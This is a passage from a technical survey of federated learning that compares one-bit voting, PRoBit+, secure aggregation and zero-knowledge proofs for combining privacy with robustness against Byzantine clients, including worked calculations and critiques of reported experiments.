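Comparing a private vote with a different robust rule can't isolate the effect of privacy, because the rules also differ. *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia, 2020) more directly compares a quantized scheme with its own differentially private version, which was less robust. This agrees with the vote threshold, although the size of the loss of robustness depends on the noise and who adds it.

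### Voting on blocks of parameters

Clients can also quantize several parameters together. *Compressed Private Aggregation* (Lang, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2023) rounds each block of an update to a point on a lattice, a regular grid in several dimensions, and then randomizes the result to get local privacy.

A simplified version shows how block size affects robustness. Suppose a block can take K values. An honest client reports the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. If all honest clients have the same value and all attackers report the same wrong one, the wrong value becomes the most common on average once

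β > (e^ε − 1)/(2e^ε + K − 2).

For K = 2, this is the threshold for one-bit votes. The next table compares blocks of signs with separate votes that split the same total privacy budget of ε = 1 equally.

| Signs in the block | Values (K) | Threshold, one report for the block | Threshold, separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 23.1% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 8 | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 8.8% | 11.1% |

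Small blocks are slightly more robust than separate votes because the client doesn't have to split its privacy budget. Blocks of four or more signs are less robust than separate votes, because there are so many possible wrong values that an honest client rarely reports the true one. Finer quantization also increases K, the number of possible values. Two parameters with four levels each have 16 possible values, and the threshold is again 8.8 per cent. In either case, a large network needs many blocks, which must all share the same privacy budget.

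## PRoBit+: estimating the average from one-bit updates

PRoBit+, short for privacy-preserving and robust bit aggregation, is a 2025 scheme by Lan and colleagues. Clients again send one random bit per parameter, but the server uses the bits to estimate the average update instead of taking a majority vote. The range b, one number per parameter, determines the rounding error, the influence of attackers and the level of privacy.

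PRoBit+ is meant for personalized federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model. Client m trains its model wₘ to minimize its own loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖wₘ − w‖², that grows with the distance between wₘ and the global model w. For example, a Welsh speaker's phone could keep a model that handles Welsh even if the global model doesn't. Each client starts a round from its own previous model, and its update is the difference between its newly trained model and w.

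### From bits to an average

Clients use one-bit stochastic rounding, sending +1 with probability (b + u)/(2b) for an update u between −b and b. If N of the M clients send +1, the server estimates the average update as

(2N − M)b/M

and adds it to the global parameter. With b = 0.01 and 62 of 100 clients sending +1, the estimate is 0.0024. A majority vote would give the same result for 51, 62 or 100 such clients.

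Lan and colleagues derive the formula by maximum likelihood. If θ is the mean of the clients' updates, each bit is +1 with probability 1/2 + θ/(2b), and the estimate is the θ that makes the observed number of +1 bits most probable. This estimate equals the average of the bits multiplied by b. They assume normally distributed updates, but the estimate's expected value equals the average of the updates whenever they all lie between −b and b. In expectation, PRoBit+ is therefore federated averaging with every coordinate of every update clamped to that range.

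The variance of the estimate is (b² − θ²)/M. With b = 0.01 and 100 clients, the standard error is about 0.001 per parameter. If the true average is 0.0005, the estimate has the wrong sign about 31 per cent of the time, although errors from different rounds partly cancel. Four times as many clients would halve the standard error, and doubling b would double it.

### How far attackers can move the estimate

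A Byzantine client that sends −1 instead of +1 lowers the estimate by 2b/M. A proportion β of Byzantine clients can therefore shift the expected estimate by at most 2βb per parameter. Over all parameters, the shift has length at most 2β‖b‖, where b is now the vector of ranges. With b = 0.01 and 10% Byzantine clients, the limit is 0.002 per parameter, however large the false updates are.

But 0.002 may be more than the honest clients contribute. Attackers who always send the bit opposite to the sign of the honest average θ reverse the expected estimate once

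β/(1 − β) > |θ|/b.

At 10 per cent, they can do this for every parameter whose honest average is below 0.0011. A range much wider than the honest updates has the same effect as a loose clipping bound.

### Sign-flipping inside the range

Stochastic rounding preserves the magnitude of both honest and false updates on average. Suppose a sign-flipping client replaces its update u with −5u before quantizing it normally. If 5|u| is at most b, the bit multiplied by b has an expected value of −5u, so the attack has the same expected effect as on federated averaging. The quantizer weakens the attack only when |u| exceeds b/5.

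The next table shows this for b = 0.01 and 10 per cent attackers, assuming that all clients would honestly send the same u.

| Honest update u | Expected contribution of an attacker | Expected average | Share of u that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.005 | 0.0004 | 40% |
| 0.002 | −0.010 | 0.0008 | 40% |
| 0.004 | −0.010 | 0.0026 | 65% |
| 0.010 | −0.010 | 0.0080 | 80% |

With deterministic signs, the vote keeps 80 per cent of its lead in every row. This helps explain why Lan and colleagues describe PRoBit+ as weaker against sign-flipping than existing one-bit methods in their Fashion-MNIST tests, which they attribute to the large amplitude of the false updates.

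A Byzantine client can bypass the quantizer. In the first row, attackers who always send −1 would change the expected average to −0.0001. The limit of 2βb covers such attackers, but the experiments probably don't include them. Lan and colleagues define each attack by the false update a client starts from, and their explanation in terms of amplitude makes sense only if the client then quantizes that update.

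### Why privacy needs a wider range

As with β-StoSign, even a client with the largest possible update must be able to send either sign, so b has to exceed that update by some margin. The size of this margin depends on the L1 sensitivity Δ₁. This is the most that replacing one record can change a client's update, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all parameters. One round satisfies (ε, 0)-differential privacy if, for every parameter,

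b ≥ max|u| + (1 + 1/ε)Δ₁,

where the maximum is over all clients.

To see why, suppose that replacing a record changes one parameter's update from u to u + v. The probability of sending +1 then changes by a factor of 1 + v/(b + u), and the logarithm of this factor is at most |v|/(b + u). The condition on b ensures that b + u is at least Δ₁/ε, so the privacy loss for this parameter is at most ε|v|/Δ₁. The argument for −1 is similar. Across all parameters, the values of |v| add up to at most Δ₁, so the total privacy loss is at most ε.

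The ε here covers the whole message, without the division among parameters that makes private votes fragile. The number of parameters still causes difficulty, because Δ₁ usually grows with it. Xiang and Su's bound of 1/h for β-StoSign relies on the same kind of condition.

Stronger privacy therefore requires a larger b, which makes the estimate noisier and gives attackers more influence. The next table uses the sensitivity from the experiments, Δ₁ = 0.0002, an assumed largest honest update of 0.01, and 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine.

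| ε per round | Smallest allowed b | Standard error of the estimate | Largest shift by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 0.0104 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 |
| 0.1 | 0.0122 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| 0.05 | 0.0142 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
| 0.01 | 0.0302 | 0.0030 | 0.0060 |

More clients would reduce the standard error, but not the largest shift attackers can cause if the Byzantine proportion stays the same. A wider range also leaves more of a sign-flipping attack at full strength. At ε = 0.01, the quantizer weakens the attack only for updates above 0.006, compared with 0.002 without privacy.

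### Choosing the range during training

The best b depends on the largest update of any client, which the server doesn't know. Lan and colleagues therefore start every b at 0.01 and adjust it each round. Each client sends one extra bit for whether its local loss rose or fell. If most report a fall, the server raises b by 1 per cent, and if most report a rise, it lowers b by 2 per cent. This allows large steps early in training and finer ones later. In tests with 20 clients, without attackers or differential privacy, adjusting b gave higher accuracy than a fixed b on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and closer to that of the best b.

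The extra bits also depend on the clients' data, but the privacy theorem doesn't cover them. Byzantine clients can lie about their loss, and if b rose in each of 300 rounds, it would end up about 20 times as large. For this reason, Lan and colleagues fix b at 0.01 in all their tests with attackers, so they have no robustness results for the automatic adjustment, which they present as a main advantage over earlier one-bit methods.

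### A convergence theorem that guarantees nothing

Lan and colleagues also give a convergence theorem. Let ζ be the list of margins between b and the average update, d the number of parameters, and L₀ the largest gradient that the assumptions allow for any client's loss. The average squared gradient over T rounds is then at most

(1/ρ) · [(F₀ − F*)/T + 2L₀(√2·β‖ζ‖ + √(Δ₁(1 + 1/ε)d‖ζ‖/M))],

where F₀ − F* is the distance of the initial loss from its minimum and ρ is a constant that must be positive. More rounds shrink only the first term. The attackers' term, with β, remains however many clients take part. Lan and colleagues write that the harm from privacy fades as 1/M. That is true of the variance of the estimate, but the last term of the theorem falls only as 1/√M.

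The requirement that ρ be positive is a more serious problem. The theorem treats training as finished once the gradient's length is at most some number α, and the formula for ρ subtracts a term proportional to L₀/α. Given the other constants, ρ can be positive only if α is greater than L₀. But under the assumptions, no gradient can be longer than L₀, so even an untrained model counts as finished.

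The cause is a loose step in the proof, which allows for an error in the server's estimate as large as the full length of the average update, even when there are no attackers. The estimate is unbiased in that case, so a more careful proof might give a useful result.

### The experiments

Lan and colleagues tested PRoBit+ on two image datasets. For Fashion-MNIST, 100 clients trained a convolutional network, and each held images from at most two of the ten classes. For CIFAR-10, 50 clients trained ResNet-18, a deeper network, and each held images from six classes. Training lasted 300 rounds, and in each round clients made five passes over their data in batches of 10, with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.5. The private version used ε = 0.1 per round.

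The table gives the final accuracy with 10 per cent Byzantine clients. "Vote" means deterministic signs with a majority vote, and "median" means the geometric median of full-precision updates.

| Dataset and attack | PRoBit+ | PRoBit+, ε = 0.1 | RSA | Vote | Median | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Gaussian | 78.24% | 77.19% | 50.89% | 76.51% | 85.27% | 10.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sign-flipping | 66.31% | 69.92% | 51.19% | 67.05% | 85.10% | 49.42% |
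| Fashion-MNIST, zero-gradient | 42.01% | 41.28% | 40.90% | 42.27% | 76.11% | 10.36% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sample duplicating | 67.68% | 70.91% | 46.47% | 59.45% | 79.91% | 85.30% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 57.74% | 56.69% | 14.35% | 10.50% | 63.14% | 14.47% |
| CIFAR-10, sign-flipping | 51.05% | 49.87% | 47.15% | 15.73% | 64.19% | 37.80% |
| CIFAR-10, zero-gradient | 49.00% | 46.82% | 15.14% | 19.87% | 64.02% | 0% |
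| CIFAR-10, sample duplicating | 56.74% | 58.11% | 17.72% | 10.66% | 63.85% | 64.03% |

The geometric median is the most accurate method in six of the eight rows, but its clients upload 32 times as much data and add no privacy noise. Under sign-flipping on CIFAR-10, PRoBit+ closes about half the accuracy gap between federated averaging and the geometric median. Some updates were probably larger than b/5, because the quantizer would not weaken this attack at all if every update were below that value. Clamping and differences in local training may also have helped.

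The Gaussian attack has little effect on PRoBit+ because nearly all of its random numbers lie so far outside the range that they become random votes, as they do with deterministic signs.

The zero-gradient attack is much more effective. With 10 per cent attackers, each sends −9 times the honest average. For parameters whose honest average is below 0.0011, this value fits inside the range and cancels the honest clients' contribution in expectation. On Fashion-MNIST, PRoBit+ is no better than the other one-bit methods under this attack and 34 points worse than the median. The 0 per cent accuracy for federated averaging on CIFAR-10 looks like a failed run, because a model that never changes should classify about one image in ten correctly.

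Under sample duplicating, federated averaging performs best on both datasets, beating PRoBit+ by 17.6 points on Fashion-MNIST and 7.3 on CIFAR-10. PRoBit+ receives the same updates on average, apart from clamping, so most of the gap probably comes from clamping and rounding. Lan and colleagues report, however, that PRoBit+ overtakes the geometric median on Fashion-MNIST when more than 30 per cent of clients are Byzantine.

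### Step size and chance in the comparison

The competing one-bit methods perform poorly on CIFAR-10, but the experiment may have put them at a disadvantage. Lan and colleagues report only one step coefficient for them, 0.01. The majority vote moves every parameter by that amount in every round, whereas PRoBit+ with 50 clients typically moves a parameter with a small average update by about 0.0014. RSA multiplies the sum of all signs by 0.01, so if its description is exact, 50 clients that agree would move a parameter by 0.5. The majority vote failed to converge on CIFAR-10 even without attackers, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about its robustness. A smaller coefficient might have helped both methods.

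Chance may also explain differences of three or four points in the table, as well as the smaller 0.7-point difference between PRoBit+ and the vote under sign-flipping on Fashion-MNIST. Privacy should slightly reduce accuracy, since it requires a wider range, but the private version of PRoBit+ is about a quarter of a point more accurate than the non-private one on average over all eight rows. It is ahead in three of them, by 1.4 to 3.6 points. If b was exactly 0.01 in both versions, as the description of the attack tests implies, they were the same algorithm and all the differences between them are random. Lan and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars.

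Without attackers or differential privacy, PRoBit+ was 1 per cent less accurate than federated averaging on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients and 3 per cent less accurate with 50. PRoBit+ became more accurate as the number of clients grew, as the theory predicts, but federated averaging improved more. If rounding error were the only difference between the methods, the gap should have narrowed.

PRoBit+ also saves less bandwidth than claimed. Each client sends one bit for every 32 it would send in federated averaging, so the total upload is 1/32 as large for any number of clients. Lan and colleagues claim 1/320 for 10 clients and 1/1,600 for 50.

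### The privacy loss over 300 rounds

The guarantee of ε = 0.1 covers one record in one round. All clients take part in all 300 rounds, so basic composition gives a total ε of 30. Advanced composition gives about 11.5 at δ = 0.00001, which means one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 100,000. Lan and colleagues mention that composition theorems could give a total but don't calculate one.

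To keep the total at ε = 1 under advanced composition, each round would have to use about ε = 0.0115. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 30 clients and no attackers, accuracy remained good down to ε = 0.05 per round but fell significantly at 0.01. So even if the assumed sensitivity were correct, a reasonable total guarantee would require a per-round ε close to the level where accuracy drops.

### The sensitivity is too small

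Lan and colleagues set Δ₁ to 0.02 times the learning rate, or 0.0002, and cite for this value the DP-RSA paper, Zhu and Ling's *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (2022). That paper uses a sensitivity of twice the step size times an assumed bound on the gradient's length, so Lan and colleagues' value would require a bound of 0.01. Zhu and Ling give no number for the bound and justify assuming one by noting that gradient clipping is standard in deep learning.

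PRoBit+ needs a limit on the sum of absolute changes after a whole round, but their formula limits only the Euclidean length of the change after one gradient step. For a network of 1,663,370 parameters, the sum can be 1,290 times the Euclidean length. If clients divide the training images equally, a round has 300 steps on Fashion-MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10. A record can also affect later rounds, because each client continues from its own previous model.

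Clipping could enforce a limit, but in the published algorithm, clients train, quantize the update and send it without clipping. Clamping each parameter between −0.01 and 0.01 wouldn't be enough, since a record could still change the sum over 1,663,370 parameters by as much as 33,000.

A sensitivity of 0.0002 is too small for a standard classifier. At the start of training, such a model gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1. If a picture of a shoe replaces a picture of trousers in a client's data, the gradient entries for the output biases of these two classes each change by about 1 for that example, or 2 in total. With a batch of 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, the replacement changes the two biases by a total of 0.002 in a single step, which is ten times the sensitivity assumed for the entire update after hundreds of steps.

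At ε = 0.1, the assumed sensitivity adds a margin of 0.0022 to b. If the true sensitivity were 0.002, the same margin would guarantee only ε = 10 per round. If it were above 0.0022, the theorem would give no guarantee. If clients clamp their updates at 0.01 and b is 0.0122, the privacy loss is still at most 2.3 per parameter, but this bound adds up to about 3.8 million per round for a network of 1,663,370 parameters. If b is only 0.01, an update at the clamping limit determines the bit with certainty, so no finite ε holds.

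The small effect of privacy in the accuracy table therefore comes from adding at most 0.0022 to the range. The table doesn't show how much real protection at ε = 0.1 would reduce accuracy.

One remedy would be to clip every update so that the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 0.0001. Two updates could then differ by at most 0.0002, and the stated guarantee would hold with b = 0.0023. But with 100 clients, the estimated average for each parameter would have a standard error of 0.00023, more than twice the total absolute change allowed in a client's entire update.

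Clients could instead clip the update to a Euclidean length of 1 and widen the range. For the same network, the sensitivity would then be up to about 2,580, and b would have to be about 28,000. Allowing δ = 0.00001 would reduce b to about 96, because the privacy loss would then depend on Euclidean length. Even so, with 100 clients the standard error would be nearly 10 per parameter, and if 10 per cent of them were Byzantine, they could shift each parameter by up to 19, although an entire honest update has a length of at most 1.

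## Quantized updates under secure aggregation

PRoBit+ needs so much noise for a large network because each client has to hide its own update from the server. If the server saw only the sum of all updates, the clients' noise would combine in that sum, so each client could add far less. Secure aggregation makes this possible without a trusted server. Clients disguise their messages with random numbers, called masks, that cancel when the server adds the messages.

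### Adding up masked integers

A mask hides a number completely only if the masked result is equally likely to be any possible value. The real numbers have no uniform distribution, and rounding errors would also keep the masks from cancelling exactly. Clients therefore have to quantize their updates, dividing each number by a step size and rounding the result to an integer. They then calculate modulo a number p, so that 0 follows p − 1. If p is prime, these integers form a finite field, which helps protocols that also multiply hidden values. To recover negative values, *ByzSecAgg* (2023), a protocol that adds a robust rule to secure aggregation, subtracts p from results in the upper half of the range.

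Suppose three clients, A, B and C, each send one number, with a step size of 0.1 and p = 101. A and B agree on the mask 57, A and C on 31, and B and C on 88. In each pair, the first client adds the mask and the second subtracts it.

| Client | Value in steps | Masks | Message modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +57 + 31 | 90 |
| B | 4 | −57 + 88 | 35 |
| C, if honest | 3 | −31 − 88 | 86 |
| C, if Byzantine | −36 | −31 − 88 | 47 |

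If C is honest, the messages add up to 211, which is 9 modulo 101, so the average is 3 steps, or 0.3. If C is Byzantine, they add up to 172, which is 71 modulo 101. The server interprets this as −30, so the average is −10 steps, or −1.0. The server received 47 from C instead of 86, but it can't tell from either number whether C is honest, because the masks make every value from 0 to 100 equally likely.

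C needs to know the sum of the other values to hit an exact target, but not to do damage. The modulus p hardly restricts C either. If honest values lie between −a and a, p must be at least 2Ma + 1 for the sum of M values to fit. C can then enter anything from −Ma to Ma, which is as much as all the clients together could honestly contribute. The server can't clip the updates, take their median or run Krum, because it can't see them individually.

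Masking also uses up some of the bandwidth that quantization saves. If 100 clients each send one sign, coded as 0 or 1, the sum can be any integer from 0 to 100, so each masked sign takes 7 bits instead of 1.

### Secrecy and the final model

Secure aggregation hides individual updates but does not limit what someone can learn from their sum, or from the model. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, for example, works on the average update, which secure aggregation releases unchanged. Colluding clients can also subtract their own updates from the sum, and if nine of ten clients do so, they recover the tenth's exact update.

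Protecting the sum itself requires noise. If the total noise must have variance σ², each of M clients can add noise with variance σ²/M. With 100 clients, each adds noise with standard deviation σ/10, whereas under local privacy each would need the full σ. The average then has as little noise as under central privacy.

This noise must also consist of integers. If clients added ordinary Gaussian noise and rounded the result, the usual privacy proof would not apply, because summing rounded values is not the same as rounding the noisy sum. The distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism instead draws an integer k with probability proportional to exp(−k²/(2s²)), where s sets the width. The sum of several such integers is not exactly discrete Gaussian, but the difference is negligible if each client's noise spans at least a few steps. The Skellam mechanism uses the difference between two independent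 Poisson counts with the same mean λ, which has variance 2λ. Sums of independent Skellam numbers are exactly Skellam, so the total noise is easy to calculate for any number of clients.

Rounding can increase an update's length and therefore its sensitivity. If it moves each of d numbers by up to one step, the update can grow by up to √d steps, or 1,290 steps for a network of 1,663,370 parameters. With a clipping bound C of 12,900 steps, this adds at most 10 per cent to the sensitivity. At ε = 0.5 per round and δ = 0.00001, the total noise then has a standard deviation of about 275,000 steps. A modulus that covers five standard deviations on either side takes 22 bits per parameter, compared with 32 bits without quantization. Larger steps would save more bits but increase the sensitivity further.

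### When clients leave out their noise

If a proportion β of clients adds no noise, the variance of the total noise falls to (1 − β)σ², and ε grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − β). An intended ε of 0.5 becomes 0.53 if 10 per cent of clients leave out their share and 0.71 if half do. Clients who add noise but tell the server what it was have the same effect, because the server can subtract it. To allow for this, each client can add noise with variance σ²/((1 − β)M). For β = 10 per cent, the standard deviation of the total noise is then 5.4 per cent higher than necessary if every client is honest.

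A Byzantine client cannot weaken the guarantee further by sending an unusual value, because it doesn't know the honest clients' noise and so can't cancel it.

Adding noise to the sum also limits the influence of a false vote. Under randomized response with a total ε of 1, one attacker could outweigh about 13,000 honest clients in a network of this size. If clients instead send their true signs and the noise is added to the hidden total, one false vote cancels one honest vote at any ε, and attackers must again make up half the clients to reverse, on average, an otherwise unanimous vote. The result of any single vote is still very uncertain, because at ε = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of about 25,000 votes per parameter, while 100 clients contribute at most 100. The 50 per cent threshold also holds only if each attacker is limited to one vote.

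### Proving that an update is short

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince others that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing the number. DP-BREM+ uses such proofs to enforce its clipping bound, which gives the same protection as clipping by the server.

The proof has to cover the update as it was before the client added noise. In the example with ε = 0.5 and 100 clients, one client's share of the noise is about 2,500 times as long as C. If a client had to prove only that its noisy message was no longer than an honest one, it could send a false update about 2,500 times as long as C and claim that it was noise. DP-BREM+ avoids this problem with its jointly generated noise.

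Clients can also prove that each number in the update lies within a permitted range. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* includes a method for checking many hidden numbers this way. Its final protocol needs only one server and tolerates clients that disconnect, whereas most protocols with comparable protection need at least two servers that do not collude. But a range limits the update's length only loosely. If the largest number in an honest update is ten times the typical size, the range must allow it, and an attacker who sets every number to the limit can send an update ten times as long as an honest one.

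BPFL, the system in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2024), requires a stronger proof. The server trains a reference model on 200 clean examples. Each client proves that its model lies within a set distance of the reference and that the cosine of the angle between the two is at least 0.99. The proof system works only with integers, so clients multiply every number by 65,536 and drop the fractional part.

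On LeNet-5, a small image network, generating a proof took 28.2 seconds and checking it took 0.24 seconds. Over the 300 rounds of training, each client would spend more than two hours on proofs. BPFL assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious. Nie and colleagues tested BPFL with 50 clients against added noise, sign-flipping and three optimized attacks, including Min-Max and Min-Sum. Compared with BPFL without attackers, accuracy fell by less than 6 percentage points on evenly divided data and less than 10 on FEMNIST, where clients' data differ.

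BPFL does not achieve its stated aim of keeping updates secret. All clients add the same mask to their models in every round. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the server can subtract one client's message from another's to get the difference between their models, but they consider this harmless. From the second round on, however, the server also holds the current global model with the same mask. Subtracting it from a client's message leaves exactly that client's update, with no differential privacy noise to obscure it.

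### Measuring distances between hidden updates

Rules such as Krum need only the distances between updates. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020), each client uses a form of secret sharing to split its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the update, and sends one part to each of two servers. Individual updates stay secret as long as the servers do not combine their parts.

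Computing a distance requires multiplying hidden numbers. For this, the servers use random numbers a and b and their product c, all of which they hold only as shares. To multiply x and y, they reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and compute shares of

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

With x = 3, y = 4, a = 7 and b = 5, this gives 35 − 20 − 7 + 4 = 12. One server learns the distances between all pairs of updates, runs the robust rule and shares the resulting weights with the other server. Together they compute the weighted sum. The protocol tolerates the same proportion of Byzantine clients as the robust rule, which is just under half for Krum. *ByzSecAgg* also runs MultiKrum on privately computed distances, but there the clients hold the shares.

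The distances between clients' updates can reveal information about a client's data. Suppose the server learns these distances and colludes with two clients, one of which sends zero and the other a vector v. The distances from these messages to an honest client's update u are ‖u‖ and ‖u − v‖, and the server can use them to compute the inner product of u and v. If v is the gradient of a particular medical record, a large inner product suggests that the record is in the honest client's data.

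The robust rule can also undo the secrecy that secure aggregation provides, because a global model updated with Krum reveals the selected client's update. MultiKrum reduces this leak by averaging several updates, but only noise gives differential privacy.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced for heterogeneous data, fits this approach well because it also needs only distances. The server knows each update's nearest neighbours, and it can calculate how far apart their averages are without seeing them. For example, if d₁₂, d₁₃ and d₂₃ are the distances between three updates, the squared distance from the first to the average of the other two is

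d₁₂²/2 + d₁₃²/2 − d₂₃²/4.

The server can therefore run Krum on the mixed updates without learning anything new. Krum then selects an average of M − f updates, so the server also avoids publishing a single client's update.

A coordinate-wise median requires comparing hidden numbers, which takes more computation. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses ABY, a toolkit that lets two parties compare two hidden numbers and select one without learning either. These operations are enough to sort hidden values and find their median. But a standard sorting procedure for 100 clients takes roughly 1,000 comparisons per parameter, or about 1.7 billion per round for a network of 1,663,370 parameters.

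### Comparing updates with a trusted gradient

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) compares each update only with a reference gradient. It uses two servers that follow the protocol and do not collude with each other, although either may collude with curious clients. A client sends its gradient g plus a mask r to the first server. The second server can generate r from a number the client gave it before training. It also computes the reference gradient on a small trusted dataset.

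Each server takes the inner product of its own vector, g + r or r, with the reference. The difference is the inner product of g with the reference, so this step needs no encryption. The length of g is harder to get:

‖g‖² = ‖g + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(g + r)·r.

The last term combines numbers that different servers hold. The second server therefore encrypts r with the Paillier system, which lets the first server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. The first server computes the term in encrypted form, and the second decrypts only the result.

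The servers then weight the gradients by FLTrust, a robust rule from 2021 that compares each gradient with a reference gradient computed on trusted examples. A gradient that points away from the reference gets a weight of zero. The servers rescale every other gradient to the reference's length and weight it in proportion to the cosine of its angle with the reference. This removes sign-flipped gradients and the extra length of enlarged ones. It also gives little weight to honest clients whose data differ from the trusted examples, so the Welsh speakers would have little influence unless those examples included Welsh text.

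Each encrypted multiplication takes about 2.9 milliseconds. For a network with 270,000 parameters and ten clients per round, the multiplications would take more than two hours on one processor core. Qin and colleagues therefore use random projection to reduce the number of dimensions in the vectors before calculating their length. Keeping 1 per cent of the dimensions reduces the time for these operations to about 78 seconds. Unlike RobAJoL, their method adds up the original gradients, so the projection causes no decompression error in the model. In tests on three networks, the projection made the whole round 25 to 35 times faster and reduced traffic between the servers about 17-fold.

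The servers have to keep the projection secret from the clients. An attacker who knew it could build a large gradient whose projection is almost zero. The servers would mistake the gradient for a very short one, and rescaling would make it enormous.

The tests used 100 clients, up to 40 per cent of them Byzantine, with ten taking part in each round. Without attackers, accuracy was comparable to that of federated averaging on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Accuracy remained stable under sign-flipping, label flipping, Gaussian noise, sixfold scaling and several optimized attacks, including Min-Max and Min-Sum. Only FLTrust without encryption was equally reliable. The tests did not include backdoors, A Little Is Enough or inner-product manipulation.

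The system needs more communication and computation than these speed-ups suggest. Masked gradients take 64 bits per parameter, twice as many as ordinary updates. The experiments set the security parameter to 512 bits, which implies a 512-bit Paillier modulus. Researchers first factored a number of that size in 1999, and a modulus long enough to be secure would make every operation much slower. Even with secure keys, the second server learns the length of each gradient and its angle to the reference, and the final model has no differential privacy.

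### Voting on hidden signs

With one-bit updates, even the sum can reveal individual votes. If the signs of three clients add up to 3, all three voted +1. Joo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Hi-SAFE*, therefore reveal only the winner, by turning the majority vote into a polynomial. For three clients, it is

F(x) = 2x³ + 4x modulo 5,

where x is the sum of the signs. F equals 1 for x = 1 or 3 and −1 for x = −1 or −3. The clients evaluate it with the same method for multiplying shares as above, so nobody sees x.

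The polynomial gets more complicated as more clients join, so Joo and colleagues let small groups vote and then combine the results. With 24 clients, this reduces each client's communication by more than 94 per cent and total communication by up to 52 per cent, while accuracy stays the same or improves. But grouping can help attackers. If 27 clients vote in nine groups of three, ten attackers can win by placing two in each of five groups, whereas winning a direct vote would take 14 attackers.

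Hi-SAFE assumes that all clients follow the protocol, so it tolerates no Byzantine clients. If two of three clients vote +1, the third can enter −3 instead of −1, which makes the sum −1 and reverses the result. Hi-SAFE keeps individual votes secret during aggregation, but it does not provide differential privacy, because clients can still infer votes from the result. With three clients, one who voted −1 and sees +1 win knows that the other two voted +1.

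Boolean secret sharing prevents oversized votes. A client splits each sign bit into two random bits whose exclusive or (XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ) equals the original, so any two bits a Byzantine client sends represent one valid vote. *FLOD* uses XOR to count how many signs of a hidden update differ from the server's own update, and removes updates that differ too much. Because it compares them with a trusted update instead of the majority, it is designed to work even if most clients are dishonest. *PARSIFAL* also filters hidden gradients before combining their signs, but looks for those unlike most honest ones. It reports up to 28 per cent better defence than recent alternatives.

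Counting hidden bits takes more work than comparing them, because XOR does not carry digits as addition does. *Sanitizer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces faster protocols for adding up large numbers of hidden bits and taking a weighted majority vote. It reports running times 19 to 23 times shorter than the state of the art, better robustness against several classic attacks, and the same accuracy as without encryption. That accuracy comparison does not measure how much is lost by using signs instead of federated averaging. It also suggests that the system adds no privacy noise, and so provides secrecy but not differential privacy. Adding jointly generated noise to the hidden count before revealing the winner would provide differential privacy and preserve the one-vote limit, but would introduce the uncertainty calculated above.

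*FedSIGN* (Guo, Xu and Zhu, 2023) relies on the signs themselves for privacy. Signs reveal less than full updates, but a deterministic sign gives no differential privacy, because one changed record can flip it with certainty. To defend against Sybil attacks, in which one adversary controls many clients, *FedSIGN* looks for suspiciously similar sign vectors. Guo and colleagues report that the number of malicious clients does not affect the defence, whether or not the honest clients have similar data.

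Such a detector limits what attackers can gain by voting together. Suppose honest clients independently send the right sign 60 per cent of the time, so that any two agree on 52 per cent of the parameters. Attackers who always send the wrong sign could win the vote with 17 per cent of the clients, but they would agree with each other completely. If each attacker instead sends the wrong sign independently 60 per cent of the time, their agreement falls to 52 per cent, but each has no more influence than an honest client, and they need half the clients to win. But if the detector measures only overall similarity, attackers can also reach 52 per cent agreement by voting together on 4 per cent of the parameters and at random on the rest. In a network of 1,663,370 parameters, that gives every attacker full influence on about 66,500 of them.

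## The accuracy cost of each protection compared with federated averaging

Papers that compare accuracy with "FedAvg" may use any of three baselines. Clean FedAvg has no attackers and no noise, so the difference from it is the total accuracy lost to the attack and the defences together. Attacked FedAvg has Byzantine clients and no defence, so the difference from it is the accuracy gained by adding a defence. Noisy FedAvg has privacy noise but no robust aggregation rule, and some papers run it with attackers while others run it without them.

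Whether a protection gains or loses accuracy can depend on whether the FedAvg baseline is also under attack. In tests by Lan and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, the differentially private version of PRoBit+ reached 69.9 per cent accuracy under sign-flipping, 20.5 points above FedAvg under the same attack. FedAvg reached 85.3 per cent even when attackers duplicated one client's update, so it probably reaches at least 85 per cent without an attack. The PRoBit+ result is about 15 points below that.

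Xia and colleagues use noisy FedAvg without attackers as their baseline. At ε = 4.5, RobAJoL's accuracy under label flipping was 15.5 points below this baseline. The stronger noise had already lowered the baseline from 84.0 to 75.8 per cent, so RobAJoL's accuracy was 23.7 points below that 84.0 per cent.

### Five conditions in one experiment

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) partly separates these costs. The paper is dated November 2024 but appeared as a preprint in September 2026. It is about banks and hospitals but uses synthetic data, with 12,000 examples and 24 features. About 30 per cent of the examples belong to a minority class that represents fraud or illness.

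Twenty clients hold uneven shares of the training data, and five of them flip their updates with s = 2. In the private versions, clients clip their updates to a length of 3 and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 per coordinate, which is 0.20 times the clipping bound. The trimmed mean discards the six highest and six lowest values in each coordinate and averages the other eight.

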